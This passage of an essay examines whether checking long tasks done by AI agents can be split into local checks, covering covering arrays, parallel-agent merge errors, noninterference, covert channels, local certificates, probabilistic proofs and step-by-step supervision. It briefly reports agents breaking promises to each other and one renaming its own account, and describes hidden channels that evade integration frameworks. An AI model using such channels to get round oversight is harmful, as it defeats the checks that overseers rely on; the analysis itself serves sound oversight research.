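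| 14 | 1,716 |

The number of tests needed to cover every pair of switches grows only as the logarithm of the number of switches. If each of the migration's 40 steps depends on one switch, nine tests cover all the pairs, and ten are enough for 80 steps.

#### Failures that need three or four conditions

The same reasoning works for larger groups. Suppose the tester sets every switch at random in each test. For a group of *t* switches, one test has a 1 in 2ᵗ chance of hitting a particular combination of settings, so the chance that *N* tests all miss it is (1 − 1/2ᵗ)ᴺ. This falls exponentially as *N* grows, while the number of combinations grows only as a power of the number of switches. Once *N* is large enough that the expected number of missed combinations is below one, some list of *N* tests must cover every combination.

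The table gives the number of tests that this argument proves is enough. Better constructions need fewer, as the nine and ten tests for pairs show.

| Switches per group | Groups among 40 switches | Groups among 80 switches | Tests enough for 40 | Tests enough for 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 780 | 3,160 | 28 | 33 |
| 3 | 9,880 | 82,160 | 85 | 101 |
| 4 | 91,390 | 1,581,580 | 220 | 265 |

Doubling the number of switches produces 17 times as many groups of four but only a fifth more tests. Group size has a larger effect, since each extra switch in a group more than doubles the number of tests.

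The approach therefore depends on each failure having few causes. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined failures in several kinds of software and found that combinations of relatively few conditions had triggered them. If that is true in general, testing all combinations up to that size is nearly as good as testing everything. This finding is probably the best reason to think that integration errors need not make checking impractical.

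#### What covering arrays assume

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo limit their conclusion to software whose variables each have only a few distinct values and whose behaviour does not depend on complicated sequences of events. The numbers above assume two values per variable. If two of the switches were dials with ten positions each, covering that pair alone would take 100 tests. An agent's step can produce any text or file, so a tester has to decide which differences matter and group the outputs accordingly. When agents work in parallel, the same steps can also succeed in one order and fail in another.

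The tester also has to know which conditions to vary, because a covering array covers only the conditions listed for it. The Ariane 5 fault needed only three conditions: the new trajectory, a routine that kept running after lift-off, and an unprotected conversion. A test combining them would have been easy to include, but the flight simulations used a model of the inertial unit, and the unit's own tests left out the new trajectory.

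Finally, someone must be able to tell whether each test passed. A crash is obvious, but a trial migration can finish normally and still produce wrong invoices. If a person needs four hours to examine each trial run, as in the invented example at the start, the nine runs for 40 steps take 36 hours. For 80 steps, ten runs of eight hours each take 80 hours. In the same example, checking every pair by hand took 65 hours for 40 steps and more than 260 for 80. Covering arrays therefore save a good deal of time at 40 steps and much more at larger sizes, though a person who examines nine similar reports in a row may become less careful.

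### What scale costs in practice

COCOMO II, a model for estimating software costs that Barry Boehm and colleagues developed using data on finished projects, makes effort proportional to program size raised to an exponent, which is about 1.10 for a typical project. Doubling the size therefore multiplies the effort by 2¹·¹⁰, or about 2.14. A program ten times as large takes 12.6 times the effort, and one a thousand times as large takes about 2,000 times the effort, or twice as much per line.

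Boehm and colleagues give two main reasons why larger projects cost more per line. People spend more time communicating, and integrating the parts of a large system takes more work. The exponent is lower when the team has built similar systems before, settles the main design risks early, and works well together. In the best cases it falls below one, so larger projects cost less per line.

An exponent of 1.10 is far below the 2 that would apply if people checked every pair of parts. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 90 grow in proportion to its size and 10 grow with the number of pairs. Doubling the size brings these to 180 and 40 hours, a total of 220, or 2.2 times the original. The exponent therefore fits a project in which roughly a tenth of the work depends on pairs. Doubling the size again would raise the total to 520 hours, 2.36 times as much, because work on pairs would have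 become a larger share. If the exponent stays near 1.10 over a wide range of sizes, engineers must be limiting the number of live interfaces by dividing their systems well.

This is encouraging for splitting the checking of AI work, but the comparison is loose. The model covers all the effort of building software, including design and coding, and gives little information about how many errors remained in the finished software. Some of the extra effort comes from human communication, which agents may handle with less effort or, judging by the agent that renamed its own account, less reliably.

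### Agents that work at the same time

When several coding agents work on one program, each usually edits its own copy, and a version-control tool merges the changes. If two agents have changed the same lines, the tool reports a merge conflict and someone has to choose between the versions. If they have changed different lines, it combines the changes without a warning, even if they are incompatible. For example, one agent might change a function to return cents instead of euros while another adds a call that expects euros. Each agent's tests pass on its own copy, but the merged program charges customers a hundred times too much. Counting merge conflicts therefore misses the integration errors that are hardest to notice.

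The number of pairs of changes that can clash in this way depends on the number of agents. Suppose *k* agents each do one step at a time, for *n* steps in total. The work takes *n*/*k* rounds, and each round contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs of steps that started without each other's changes, which makes *n*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs in total. With four agents, 40 steps produce 60 such pairs and 80 steps produce 120. But if the company doubles the number of agents to finish the 80 steps by the same deadline, they produce 280 pairs, nearly five times as many as the original 40 steps. The number of pairs grows linearly with the number of steps if the team's size is fixed, and quadratically if the team grows in proportion to the number of steps.

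#### Finding faults between pairs of files

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, describes a February 2026 experiment in which agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The agents worked at the same time on a shared code base, and each claimed a task before starting so that two agents wouldn't do the same work. FM-Agent later found the missing keyword in this compiler.

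Dividing the work among the agents succeeded as long as there were many separate failing tests. It failed when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were not the problem. If it failed, the script switched some of them back to GCC to narrow down the cause. Different agents could then work on bugs in different files.

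Some pairs of files worked when the new compiler handled either of them, and failed when it handled both. To isolate these, Carlini used delta debugging, a method that repeatedly shrinks a failing case while making sure that it still fails. In a simple version, suppose the new compiler has compiled 1,024 files, the kernel fails, and exactly one pair is responsible:

1. Split the files into two halves and try each half with the new compiler, leaving the rest to GCC. If one half fails alone, it contains the pair, so repeat the step with that half.
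2. If both halves work, each contains one file of the pair. Keep the whole of one half on the new compiler and halve the other repeatedly until a single file remains.
3. Keep that file on the new compiler and search the other half in the same way.

Finding a faulty pair among 1,024 files takes at most about 20 trial kernels, although the files form 523,776 pairs. Each time the number of files doubles, the search needs about two more trials. So finding a fault that is known to exist between two parts can take few trials even when the number of possible pairs is very large. The search takes longer if several pairs are faulty or if the kernel fails only some of the time.

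The method needs a reference that is already correct and can replace any part of the work, and few long tasks have one. The billing migration comes close, since the company could run the old and new systems side by side for a month and compare the bills. If an agent writes a program from scratch, there is nothing to compare it with, and the only evidence of a fault may be a wrong result at the end.

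#### Cooperation between coding agents

*CooperBench* (2026) tested cooperation under more controlled conditions by having two agents add different features to the same code and letting them message each other. The pairs succeeded less often than a single agent that added both features. Their messages were often vague or badly timed, and agents sometimes broke promises or misunderstood what the other was doing. An agent working alone has no partner to misunderstand, but it takes longer and its record of the work keeps growing.

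The features were compatible, so a planner might have prevented some of these failures by specifying the shared parts in advance. Agents in the compiler project cooperated mostly through tests and shared files, which leave less room for misunderstanding than conversation does. Together, the two results suggest that parallel agents need explicit interfaces more than better ways to talk, but neither project tested this directly.

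The effort of looking for integration errors grows somewhat faster than the task if failures involve only a few conditions, the conditions are known and the number of agents stays fixed. For a task of *n* steps, the number of end-to-end tests then grows as log *n* and the length of each test grows as *n*, so the total effort grows as *n* log *n*. Doubling the billing migration from 40 steps to 80 multiplies this effort by about 2.2, close to the 2.14 that COCOMO II gives for all software effort. If the number of agents grows with the task, or if people have to examine each pair of steps separately, doubling the task roughly quadruples the effort.

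## Requirements that only the whole can meet

Trial runs of the whole billing migration can show whether it meets a global property, but only for the data in the trial, and a person may need hours to judge each run. If reviewers could check the property step by step, their work would grow in proportion to the size of the task. Whether this is possible depends on the property.

### Totals, limits and records

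Some global properties can be checked entirely step by step. Suppose customers owe the company €4.2 million when the migration starts, and the company wants the same total at the end. Reviewers can use the invariant that, after every step, the unpaid invoices in the old system, in the new one and in transit between them add up to €4.2 million. A step that moves an invoice must take an amount from one place and add the same amount to another, which a reviewer can check from that step alone. If all 40 steps pass, the final total is right.

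An invariant catches only errors that make it false. For example, moving Smith's invoice to Jones's account leaves the total unchanged. A separate total for each customer would catch this, but it would still miss an invoice with the wrong due date. Each extra invariant adds a check to every step.

A planner can divide a time limit into budgets for each step. If the migration has to finish in eight hours, each of the 40 steps can have 12 minutes. But then a step that takes 13 minutes fails its check even if the others finish early, so it makes sense to keep a reserve, for example by giving each step 10 minutes and holding back the other 80. For memory, steps that run one after another and free what they used need only as much as the largest step, while steps that run at the same time need the sum.

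A limit on the chance of failure can also be split into a budget for each step. The chance that at least one step fails is never more than the sum of the steps' individual chances of failing, even if the failures are correlated. If the limit for the whole task is 10%, each of 40 steps can therefore have a 0.25% chance of failing, close to the 0.26% that the formula for independent errors gave.

The rule that no customer pays twice for the same month is harder to split, because each charge in a duplicate pair looks normal alone. The usual solution is a shared record with one entry per customer and month. Before charging, a step looks for an entry. If there is none, the step adds one and makes the charge. For 10,000 charges this takes 10,000 lookups, while comparing every pair would take almost 50 million comparisons.

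The record works only under conditions that no single step can guarantee. Every charge has to go through it, including those from the old system's last billing run. The lookup and the new entry have to happen as one action, or two agents could each find no entry and charge the customer. If a step crashes after adding the entry but before charging, a retry will skip a customer who never paid. If the step charges first, a crash before it adds the entry could lead a retry to charge the customer twice. Some payment services prevent the second charge by accepting a unique reference with each charge and rejecting any repeat.

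Other requirements may not split at all. Suppose the company wanted the new system so that support staff could answer billing questions faster. All 40 steps might meet their specifications and still leave staff searching three screens for a refund. The design may also be incoherent, with one agent recording refunds as negative invoices and another as account credits, though either choice would be reasonable alone. A planner can prevent some of this by writing conventions into the contracts, but only if someone thinks of those conventions first. Someone therefore has to use the finished system to find out whether it serves its purpose.

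### Two secure parts that leak together

Secrecy can't always be checked one step at a time. Under one of the most natural definitions of secrecy, a migration can reveal confidential data as a whole even if none of its steps reveals any.

That definition is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed in 1982. It separates users with access to confidential data from users who see only public output. A system satisfies noninterference if removing everything the first group did would not change what the second group sees. For example, a public status page about the migration would have to look the same no matter what the staff who handle payment data had done.

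*Multilevel Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, gives a small example of how this can fail. A device takes two confidential bits, *A* and *B*, and has one confidential output and one public output. It generates a random bit *R*, sends it to the confidential output, and sends *A* ⊕ *B* ⊕ *R* to the public output, where ⊕ gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Whatever *A* and *B* are, the public output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it reveals nothing about them.

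Now add a second part, a relay that copies a confidential input to a confidential output. It has no public output, so it can't leak anything either. Connect the device's confidential output to the relay, and the relay to input *B*. Then *B* equals *R*, and the public output is *A* ⊕ *R* ⊕ *R*, which is always *A*. Anybody who can see the public output can now read the secret. (Anderson's version has a plain wire instead of the relay.)

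The device was secure only if *B* was independent of *R*. A contract could include this assumption, but a reviewer can't test it from the value of *B* in one run, because 0 and 1 are both legitimate inputs.

In a better-known example by the security researcher Daryl McCullough, the secret never appears at a public output. The example, which McLean (1994) analyses in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, has two systems that process confidential messages. Suppose that when a public user cancels the processing, a system with no message in progress reports "nothing to cancel" half the time. A system with a message still in progress never reports this.

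Suppose each system alone works so fast that it has always finished its messages when the cancellation arrives. The public user then sees "nothing to cancel" half the time, whatever the confidential users do. But if each system passes its messages on to the other, a message can circulate indefinitely, and one of the two systems always has it. The public user sees these reports:

| Systems that report "nothing to cancel" | No confidential message | A message circulating |
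|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 50% |
| Only the first | 25% | 25% |
| Only the second | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 25% | 0% |

If both systems report "nothing to cancel", the public user knows that there was no confidential message. A malicious program with confidential access can therefore leak information by choosing whether to start a message. McLean puts the capacity of this channel at about 0.17 bits per cancellation (calculating it from the percentages gives 0.16). Sending a 128-bit encryption key would take roughly 800 cancellations.

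McLean identifies feedback as the cause. A version of noninterference for systems that make random choices still holds when one system passes its output to the next, but may fail when the second also sends output back to the first. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, likewise proved that noninterference composes without feedback, and found a way to connect systems with feedback that preserves it. A chain of 40 steps in which nothing flows back is therefore the favourable case. Feedback arises when agents message each other or when a later step returns work for repair.

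Some stricter definitions still hold under feedback. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, proposed one called restrictiveness. McLean proposed a simpler one called separability, which requires that any confidential activity be possible alongside any public activity. The drawback is that public events may not influence confidential ones, so a system could not, for example, record public activity in an audit file and send that file out on a confidential channel.

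Even without feedback, the whole may break a rule that each part follows. *Multilevel Security* describes a military rule that let one computer handle Unclassified to Secret data, or Confidential to Top Secret, but never Unclassified and Top Secret together. Connecting one computer of each kind at the Secret level breaks the rule. Similarly, payment data could reach the public status page during the migration if one agent may read the data and write shared notes, while another may read the notes and edit the page.

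### Requirements on sets of runs

Reviewers usually judge a requirement one run at a time, and a system meets it if every run does. Under noninterference, however, whether a run is acceptable depends on whether the system could also produce a run with the same public events but no confidential activity. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls any requirement on a set of runs a hyperproperty. A limit on the average response time over all runs is another example, because a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

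Hyperproperties undermine the assumption behind contracts that any implementation meeting the contract is acceptable. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, chosen at random. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that they must not depend on the secret. An implementation that always outputs the secret produces only outputs that the original allowed, but it violates the policy. In the migration, a contract might let a step print any ten-digit reference number on an invoice. If the step always used the customer's phone number, every invoice would pass its local check while disclosing that number.

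Reviewers have to compare runs to find such a fault. Clarkson and Schneider show that invariants are enough to prove a hyperproperty if a fixed number of runs can demonstrate any violation of it. If two runs are enough, a checker can follow two copies of the system with different secrets and verify that their public outputs stay equal. A model with 1,000 states then has up to a million pairs of states. Clarkson and Schneider had no complete method for other hyperproperties. Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) surveys the specification languages and checking methods developed since.

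Testing may take less work than proof for ordinary software, since a tester can run the same migration twice with different confidential data and compare what the public sees. With AI agents, two runs may differ by chance, so the tester has to compare frequencies over many runs. Suppose a phrase appears on the status page in 50% of runs with one set of payment data and 45% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 1,560 runs with each set.

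### Certificates for global facts

A **certificate** is extra information attached to a result so that checking it takes less work. The shared record of charges is close to being one. Another would be a list of all charges sorted by customer and month, which puts any duplicates next to each other. For 10,000 charges, a reviewer then needs only 9,999 comparisons between neighboring entries, plus a check that the list is complete.

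Computer scientists have studied what certificates can prove when each checker sees only a small part of the whole. Amos Korman, Shay Kutten and David Peleg introduced proof labelling schemes, and Göös and Suomela's *Locally Checkable Proofs* (2011) extended the theory. In their setting, every member of a network receives a certificate for a claim about the network and examines only the part within a fixed distance. If the claim is true, there must be certificates that every member accepts, and if it is false, at least one member must object, whatever the certificates contain.

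Suppose reviewers form a ring, each with a unique name, and can talk only to the people on either side. They want to split into a day shift and a night shift so that no two neighbours work the same shift. This amounts to colouring a ring with two colours, which is possible exactly when the number of reviewers is even. No reviewer can tell from their own place whether the number is even, because a large even ring and a large odd one look the same from there.

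One bit per reviewer is enough to prove that a ring of reviewers can be divided into day and night shifts with no two neighbours on the same shift. Each reviewer gets a card marked day or night and checks that both neighbours' cards show the other shift. In a ring with an odd number of reviewers, two neighbours must have the same shift however the cards are filled in, so at least one reviewer objects.

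To prove that neighbours can't all have different shifts, the cards have to show that the ring has an odd number of people. The cards could alternate the shifts and put a star at the one place where two neighbours share a shift. But a ring of ten with two stars on opposite sides looks locally like a ring of five with one star, so everyone in it would accept the false claim that their ring is odd.

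Cards with numbers solve this. Each card shows the name of one reviewer, the leader, and the holder's position, counting round from the leader at 0. The reviewers make these checks:

1. Both neighbours' cards show the same leader.
2. Only the leader has position 0.
3. Every other reviewer has one neighbour with a position one lower. The other neighbour's position is one higher, or is 0 at the end of the count.
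4. The leader's neighbours have position 1 and the last position, which must be even.

Everyone accepts in a ring of five, where the positions run from 0 to 4, but the leader objects in a ring of ten, where they run from 0 to 9. Writing a position takes about 10 bits in a ring of 1,000 and 20 bits in a ring of a million, so the number of bits on each card grows as the logarithm of the ring's size.

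Göös and Suomela proved that much shorter cards can't work. They build rings of odd length by joining a left half to a right half. If the cards are short, there are so few possible cards that there must be two left halves and two right halves whose four possible rings all have the same cards around the join. Joining all four halves then makes a ring twice as long, so its length is even. But every reviewer in this ring sees the same names and cards as in one of the odd rings, so they all accept the false claim that its length is odd.

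#### When certificates become very large

For some properties of networks, certificates must be far larger. The table gives their size for *n* members, ignoring constant factors, and how the total changes if the network grows from 40 members to 80.

| Claim | Certificate per member | Increase in total size |
|---|---|---|
| A ring has a two-colouring | 1 bit | 2 times |
| A ring has no two-colouring | log *n* | about 2.4 times |
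| A tree can be rearranged onto itself with every member moving | *n* | 4 times |
| A network has no three-colouring | between *n*²/log *n* and *n*² | about 7 to 8 times |
| A network is symmetric | *n*² | 8 times |

A network is symmetric if some members could change places without altering the pattern of links. Checking this can require long cards. Suppose a long chain connects two groups of *k* people, and neither group is symmetric by itself. The network is then symmetric only if both groups have the same pattern of links. A group has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 possible links, so describing its pattern takes roughly that many bits, and the cards along the chain have to carry that description from one group to the other. If the cards are too short, two different patterns will produce the same cards on the chain. Someone could then join a group with one pattern to a group with the other, and no reviewer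 would see anything wrong.

Any property of a connected network that a computer can decide can be checked locally with at most a constant times *n*² bits per member. Each member can get a description of the whole network, compare it with the neighbours' copies and with its own surroundings, and work out whether the property holds. For symmetry, therefore, local checking is no better than giving every member a description of the whole network.

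*Complexity landscape for local certification* (2025) proves that for every growth rate between log *n* and *n*², some property needs certificates of that size. The size can also differ greatly between proving that something exists and proving that it doesn't. Two bits per member are enough to show that a network has a three-colouring, because the colours themselves are the certificate, but showing that it has none takes almost as much as describing the network.

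Reviewers who look further can use smaller certificates. *Distributed Computation with Local Advice* (2024) reports a result that, on rings, trees and grids, certificates shrink in proportion to the distance *T* that each reviewer can see. On a ring, though, a reviewer who sees *T* places in each direction reads about 2*T* certificates, each 1/*T* as long, so the total length stays about the same. *Survey of Distributed Decision* (2016) describes a similar trade-off for proving that a set of links is the cheapest one that connects a network. The proof takes about log² *n* bits per member if the members exchange certificates once, but only about log *n* bits if they can exchange messages for about log² *n* rounds.

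These are worst cases, and the steps of a billing migration are connected more simply than the networks in the proofs. The results still rule out a general method for efficiently checking every global property from local views alone.

### Checking a computation in a few places

The lower bounds assume that reviewers never use chance and never look outside their own surroundings. Probabilistically checkable proofs avoid both restrictions.

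If two files of 1,000 numbers differ in one place, a reviewer who compares one randomly chosen place has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the difference. The reviewer can instead treat each file's numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial, do all the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime slightly above a million, and compare the two polynomials' values at one random point. Two different polynomials of this length agree at no more than 999 of the million or so possible points, so this comparison finds the difference at least 99.9% of the time.

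The PCP theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved in 1992, does something similar for proofs. Any proof that a computer can check line by line has a longer version that a checker can test by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes, and any attempted proof of a false statement fails at least half the time. It passes 20 independent tests less than once in a million attempts. The proof has to be complete before anyone chooses which bits to read, and the checker has to know exactly what the statement is.

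Incrementally verifiable computation, which Paul Valiant proposed in 2008, suits a long task better because the proof is built as the work proceeds. After each step, the program produces a short proof that the step followed correctly from the previous state and that the previous state's proof was valid. The last proof therefore covers the whole history but is no longer than the first, so a reviewer of a million-step computation needs only the final state and one short proof. Unlike the PCP theorem, the method relies on cryptographic assumptions, so its proofs are convincing only if forging them is too difficult in practice.

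Both methods move the work to whoever produces the proof, and producing it usually takes many times as much computation as the original task. This may still be worthwhile if it saves human attention. Both methods also work for global properties. For example, a short proof can settle whether a file of charges lists the same customer and month twice, without anyone comparing the charges, because the question is precise.

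But like the proofs about verified software, these proofs cover only the formal statement, so a conversion program that reads cents as euros could still have a valid proof that it ran correctly. When a language model performs the step, the proof could establish that this model produced this text from this input, but not that the text is right. A requirement such as "staff can find refunds quickly" has no formal statement to prove. The usefulness of these methods therefore depends much more on whether somebody can state a requirement precisely than on whether the requirement is local.

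### Why aircraft are certified as a whole

In *Modular Certification* (2001), Rushby wrote that there was no established way to certify an aircraft's software components separately from the aircraft. He added in later slides, *Compositional Certification*, that he knew of no stringent certification regime that endorsed assembling a safety case from those of the parts. Certifiers looked at the whole system and inside every component because the components could interact.

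Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, thinks the main difficulty with modular certification is failure. Engineers define interfaces for normal operation, but a failing part can affect others in ways those interfaces don't cover. Concorde's tyres normally affected the rest of the aircraft through mechanical forces and heat, but a disintegrating tyre could also pierce the fuel tanks in the wings. No specification of the tyre alone would have included this. Another aircraft might not have this hazard, and the only way to find out is to examine the tyre on that aircraft. Rushby concludes that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible.

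For software components on a shared computer, Rushby thinks a narrower version could work. It has three parts:

- **Partitioning.** The shared system prevents a failed component from altering another's data or using up its computing time. The failed component can then cause harm only by supplying bad data or doing its own job badly.
- **Assumptions about failure.** Assume-guarantee contracts also cover abnormal behaviour, so a component's contract states what it still delivers when its neighbours fail.
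- **Controlled failure.** One component's fault must not push its neighbours into worse and worse states, which Rushby calls a domino effect.

The third part also keeps the number of cases manageable. Forty components that can each be working or failed have 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. Rushby ranks guarantees by level, with 0 for normal operation and higher numbers for more degraded service. For each component and each level *i*, the reviewer shows that the component delivers level *i* or better if its own faults are no worse than level *i* and everything it interacts with delivers level *i* or better. With three levels, this takes 120 checks for 40 components and 240 for 80.

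If the migration's currency step loses its connection and uses yesterday's exchange rates, marked as old, its output might count as level 1. The invoice step must then also deliver at least level 1, perhaps by marking the affected invoices as provisional, rather than stopping altogether.

Rushby also advises against letting one component control another's progress. A sender that waits for an acknowledgement will wait forever if the receiver has failed. The agent that spent 81 turns waiting for a reply from the wrong colleague had this problem, and a time limit on waiting would have been a simple local fix.

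#### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that "safety is a system property, not a component property" (quoted in Understanding Society's *System safety engineering*, 2014). She concludes that engineers must control it at the level of the system. According to the trade magazine Control, she argues that accidents increasingly happen without any component failing, because the design lets working components interact dangerously. Ariane 5's inertial unit did what its specification required, so making it meet that specification more reliably would not have saved the rocket.

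Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers identify the hazardous states of the whole system and then impose constraints to prevent them. One of her examples, quoted in Understanding Society's *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), is that a machine's power must never be on while its access door is open. This constraint applies to the door and the power supply together.

However, a switch in the door frame that cuts the power can enforce the constraint, and an engineer can test the switch without examining the rest of the machine. Recognising that the machine needs the switch is harder, because it takes knowledge of the whole. Leveson's argument is therefore stronger as an account of where safety requirements come from than as an argument against local checks, since a well-chosen constraint can make those checks possible.

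### Restricting how parts can interact

Supporters of splitting can reply that designers can restrict how the parts interact. In *Compositional Assurance*, Rushby describes integration frameworks, which guarantee some properties of the whole even if the components are faulty or malicious. For the migration, a framework might send every charge through one program that holds the record of charges and rejects duplicates. Another program, with no access to payment data, would be the only one that can edit the status page. Reviewers would examine these two programs very carefully once, and a longer task would add little to that work.

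This is probably the best answer to the problem of global properties, but a framework controls only the interactions its designers know about. *Multilevel Security* describes how a program can signal to another by changing the clock speed of the processor core it runs on, which transmits tens of bits per second. At best, developers of ordinary operating systems have consistently limited such hidden channels to about one bit per second. In the migration, the daily limit on requests to the bank could be a hidden channel, because an agent that uses up the allowance changes what the others can do.

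Parts can also interact through the outside world. Suppose the old system mails a final paper invoice and the new one sets up an automatic debit for the same month. The customer pays the invoice and the bank also collects the debit. The two steps share no data, and each program may have made only one charge. Someone who knows how customers behave has to foresee the double payment.

Restrictions also reduce functionality. Traditional aircraft software had a separate computer for each function, which kept faults from spreading but was expensive and limited what the functions could do together. The industry therefore moved towards shared computers, which need partitioning because they lack that physical separation.

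Governments spent billions of dollars on military computer systems meant to handle several levels of secrecy at once. *Multilevel Security* reports that many applications had to be rewritten and that files tended to drift to higher classifications than they needed. Some components accumulated so many labels that no single user could access them, so designers moved them into the trusted core that evaluators had to examine. As the core grew, evaluation became more expensive. Most government systems now run at one level each, on separate networks. This history suggests that a few crude barriers work better than many finely adjusted ones, and that the work of checking a framework stays fixed only if people resist adding exceptions.

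Checking invariants, budgets and shared records takes work proportional to the number of steps times the number of requirements. That work grows linearly with the number of steps if the number of requirements stays fixed, and quadratically if requirements increase in proportion to steps. Certificates checked from purely local views can grow at rates from linear to cubic in the number of steps. For precisely stated requirements, however, probabilistic proofs can keep the checker's work nearly constant, while the prover's work grows slightly faster than the task. Judging whether the whole is coherent and fit for its purpose takes human time roughly in proportion to how much of it someone has to read or use, and more if they also have to compare distant parts.

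## Steps judged by people or models instead of proofs

Suppose that, before the billing migration, the company asked an agent whether to migrate at all. The agent reads the supplier contracts, estimates the savings, guesses how many customers would leave, and recommends going ahead. There is no formal statement to prove, and nobody can do a trial run because the company makes the decision only once, so somebody has to read the argument and judge it. Research, legal work and most business analysis are like this.

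An argument without a formal proof still has steps, and a reviewer can check a step locally by judging whether it follows from what it rests on. For example, the claim that support costs will fall by €200,000 a year might rest on figures for call volumes and salaries. A reviewer who sees only the claim and those figures can judge whether it follows.

### Factored cognition

Factored cognition means breaking reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. In a thought experiment by Ought, a nonprofit that studied the idea, a person has 15 minutes to answer a question from an unfamiliar field of physics. That isn't enough time, so the person may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes. In the next version, each copy gets 100 copies of its own. Two levels of delegation provide 10,100 copies and about 2,500 hours of work, though nobody works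 for more than 15 minutes or sees the whole problem.

If every question splits into two, an answer that rests on *n* basic questions also needs *n* − 1 steps that each combine two answers. Checking everything takes 2*n* − 1 small checks (79 for 40 basic questions, 159 for 80), so the number of checks grows in proportion to the size of the problem.

Models could take the place of the copies, as Beth Barnes described on the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. They then train a second model to imitate a whole team, in which a person splits a problem and passes the parts to the first model. Each repetition adds a level to the tree. Paul Christiano proposed this approach and called it iterated distillation and amplification.

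It is not known whether every hard question can be split this way. *AGISF Week 4*, a set of course notes from 2023, gives two reasons for doubt. The first is that Garry Kasparov beat a large group of amateurs who played chess against him together in 1999, although they had help from strong players. The second comes from an OpenAI system from 2021 that summarised books by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries, and so on. Most of its summaries were good, but the method may miss the overall plot. A detail that matters only because of something 200 pages later looks unimportant to whoever summarises its page, and if they leave it out, no later step can recover it.

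### Judges who see one step

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument when each person sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example, that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that undermined these steps.

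Some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and its quotes. None of the judges saw the review. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if every step did. For comparison, other judges saw the main claim alone, or with quotes but no subclaims.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
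|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Claim, subclaims and quotes, split into steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy because Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the results. For each row, it picked the rule that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true. Under another plausible rule, the judges of the split arguments accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones, which is little better than chance. Ought says the results don't show whether splitting into subclaims works better than showing judges the quotes directly. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

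#### Where splitting lost information

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like teenagers. The review showed that they were immature people in their twenties, but only through scattered details, such as a mention that one had graduated from college. The second expert couldn't fit those details into a short quote, so the judges had no way of knowing the characters were older.

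Another argument was for the false claim that a reviewer was glad a film's *political* statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the review emphasised the film's politics, that the film had a politically charged reception, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges didn't notice that no subclaim connected the excitement to the politics, and the second expert, who could only answer with quotes, couldn't point out the gap. In eight of the nine false arguments that passed, judges overlooked missing evidence of this kind.

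Splitting also made some true claims look weak. One review described a decent woman who suffers one small indignity after another until she snaps. No single sentence shows that the reviewer liked the film, but the whole paragraph does. Ought expects larger trees to help with such cases but had not tested this. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the arguments also contributed to the failure of eight of the 12 true claims that failed, so some of them would have passed with better preparation.

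#### Longer arguments and false alarms

The split arguments had about four steps each. The rule that every step must pass becomes stricter as arguments get longer. If judges wrongly reject a sound step 5% of the time, a sound argument of four steps passes 81% of the time, one of 40 steps 13%, and one of 100 steps less than 1%.

A company could have someone re-examine the rejected steps, about five in every hundred, but that work grows in proportion to the length of the argument. It could instead make the judges more lenient, but this works only if false steps look clearly worse than sound ones. In Ought's data, the more sceptical judges rated at least one step below 25% in only nine of the 25 false arguments, and in one of the 24 true ones.

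### Supervising steps or final answers

Developers face the same choice when they train a model. Ought distinguishes process-based systems, in which people supervise each step of a procedure they understand, from outcome-based systems, which developers train end to end on the final result. Outcome-based training can reward a solution in which two errors cancel out. It also needs a result to judge, and nobody will know for years whether the migration advice was right. Process-based training avoids both problems, but it rewards steps that look right to the judges, even when they are wrong.

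The best-known early comparison is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained two models to score solutions to maths problems, one on people's verdicts on each step and the other only on whether the final answer was correct. When each model chose from many attempted solutions, the one trained on steps picked a correct solution more often. People marked each solution only as far as its first wrong step, since later steps may follow correctly from a mistake.

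A reviewer also needs to find the first wrong step to start a repair, and this gets harder as the task gets longer, even if the reviewer judges each step equally well. Suppose a reviewer wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps and always recognises a wrong one. The reviewer will reach a first error at step 10 without a false alarm 83% of the time, but a first error at step 60 only 30% of the time.

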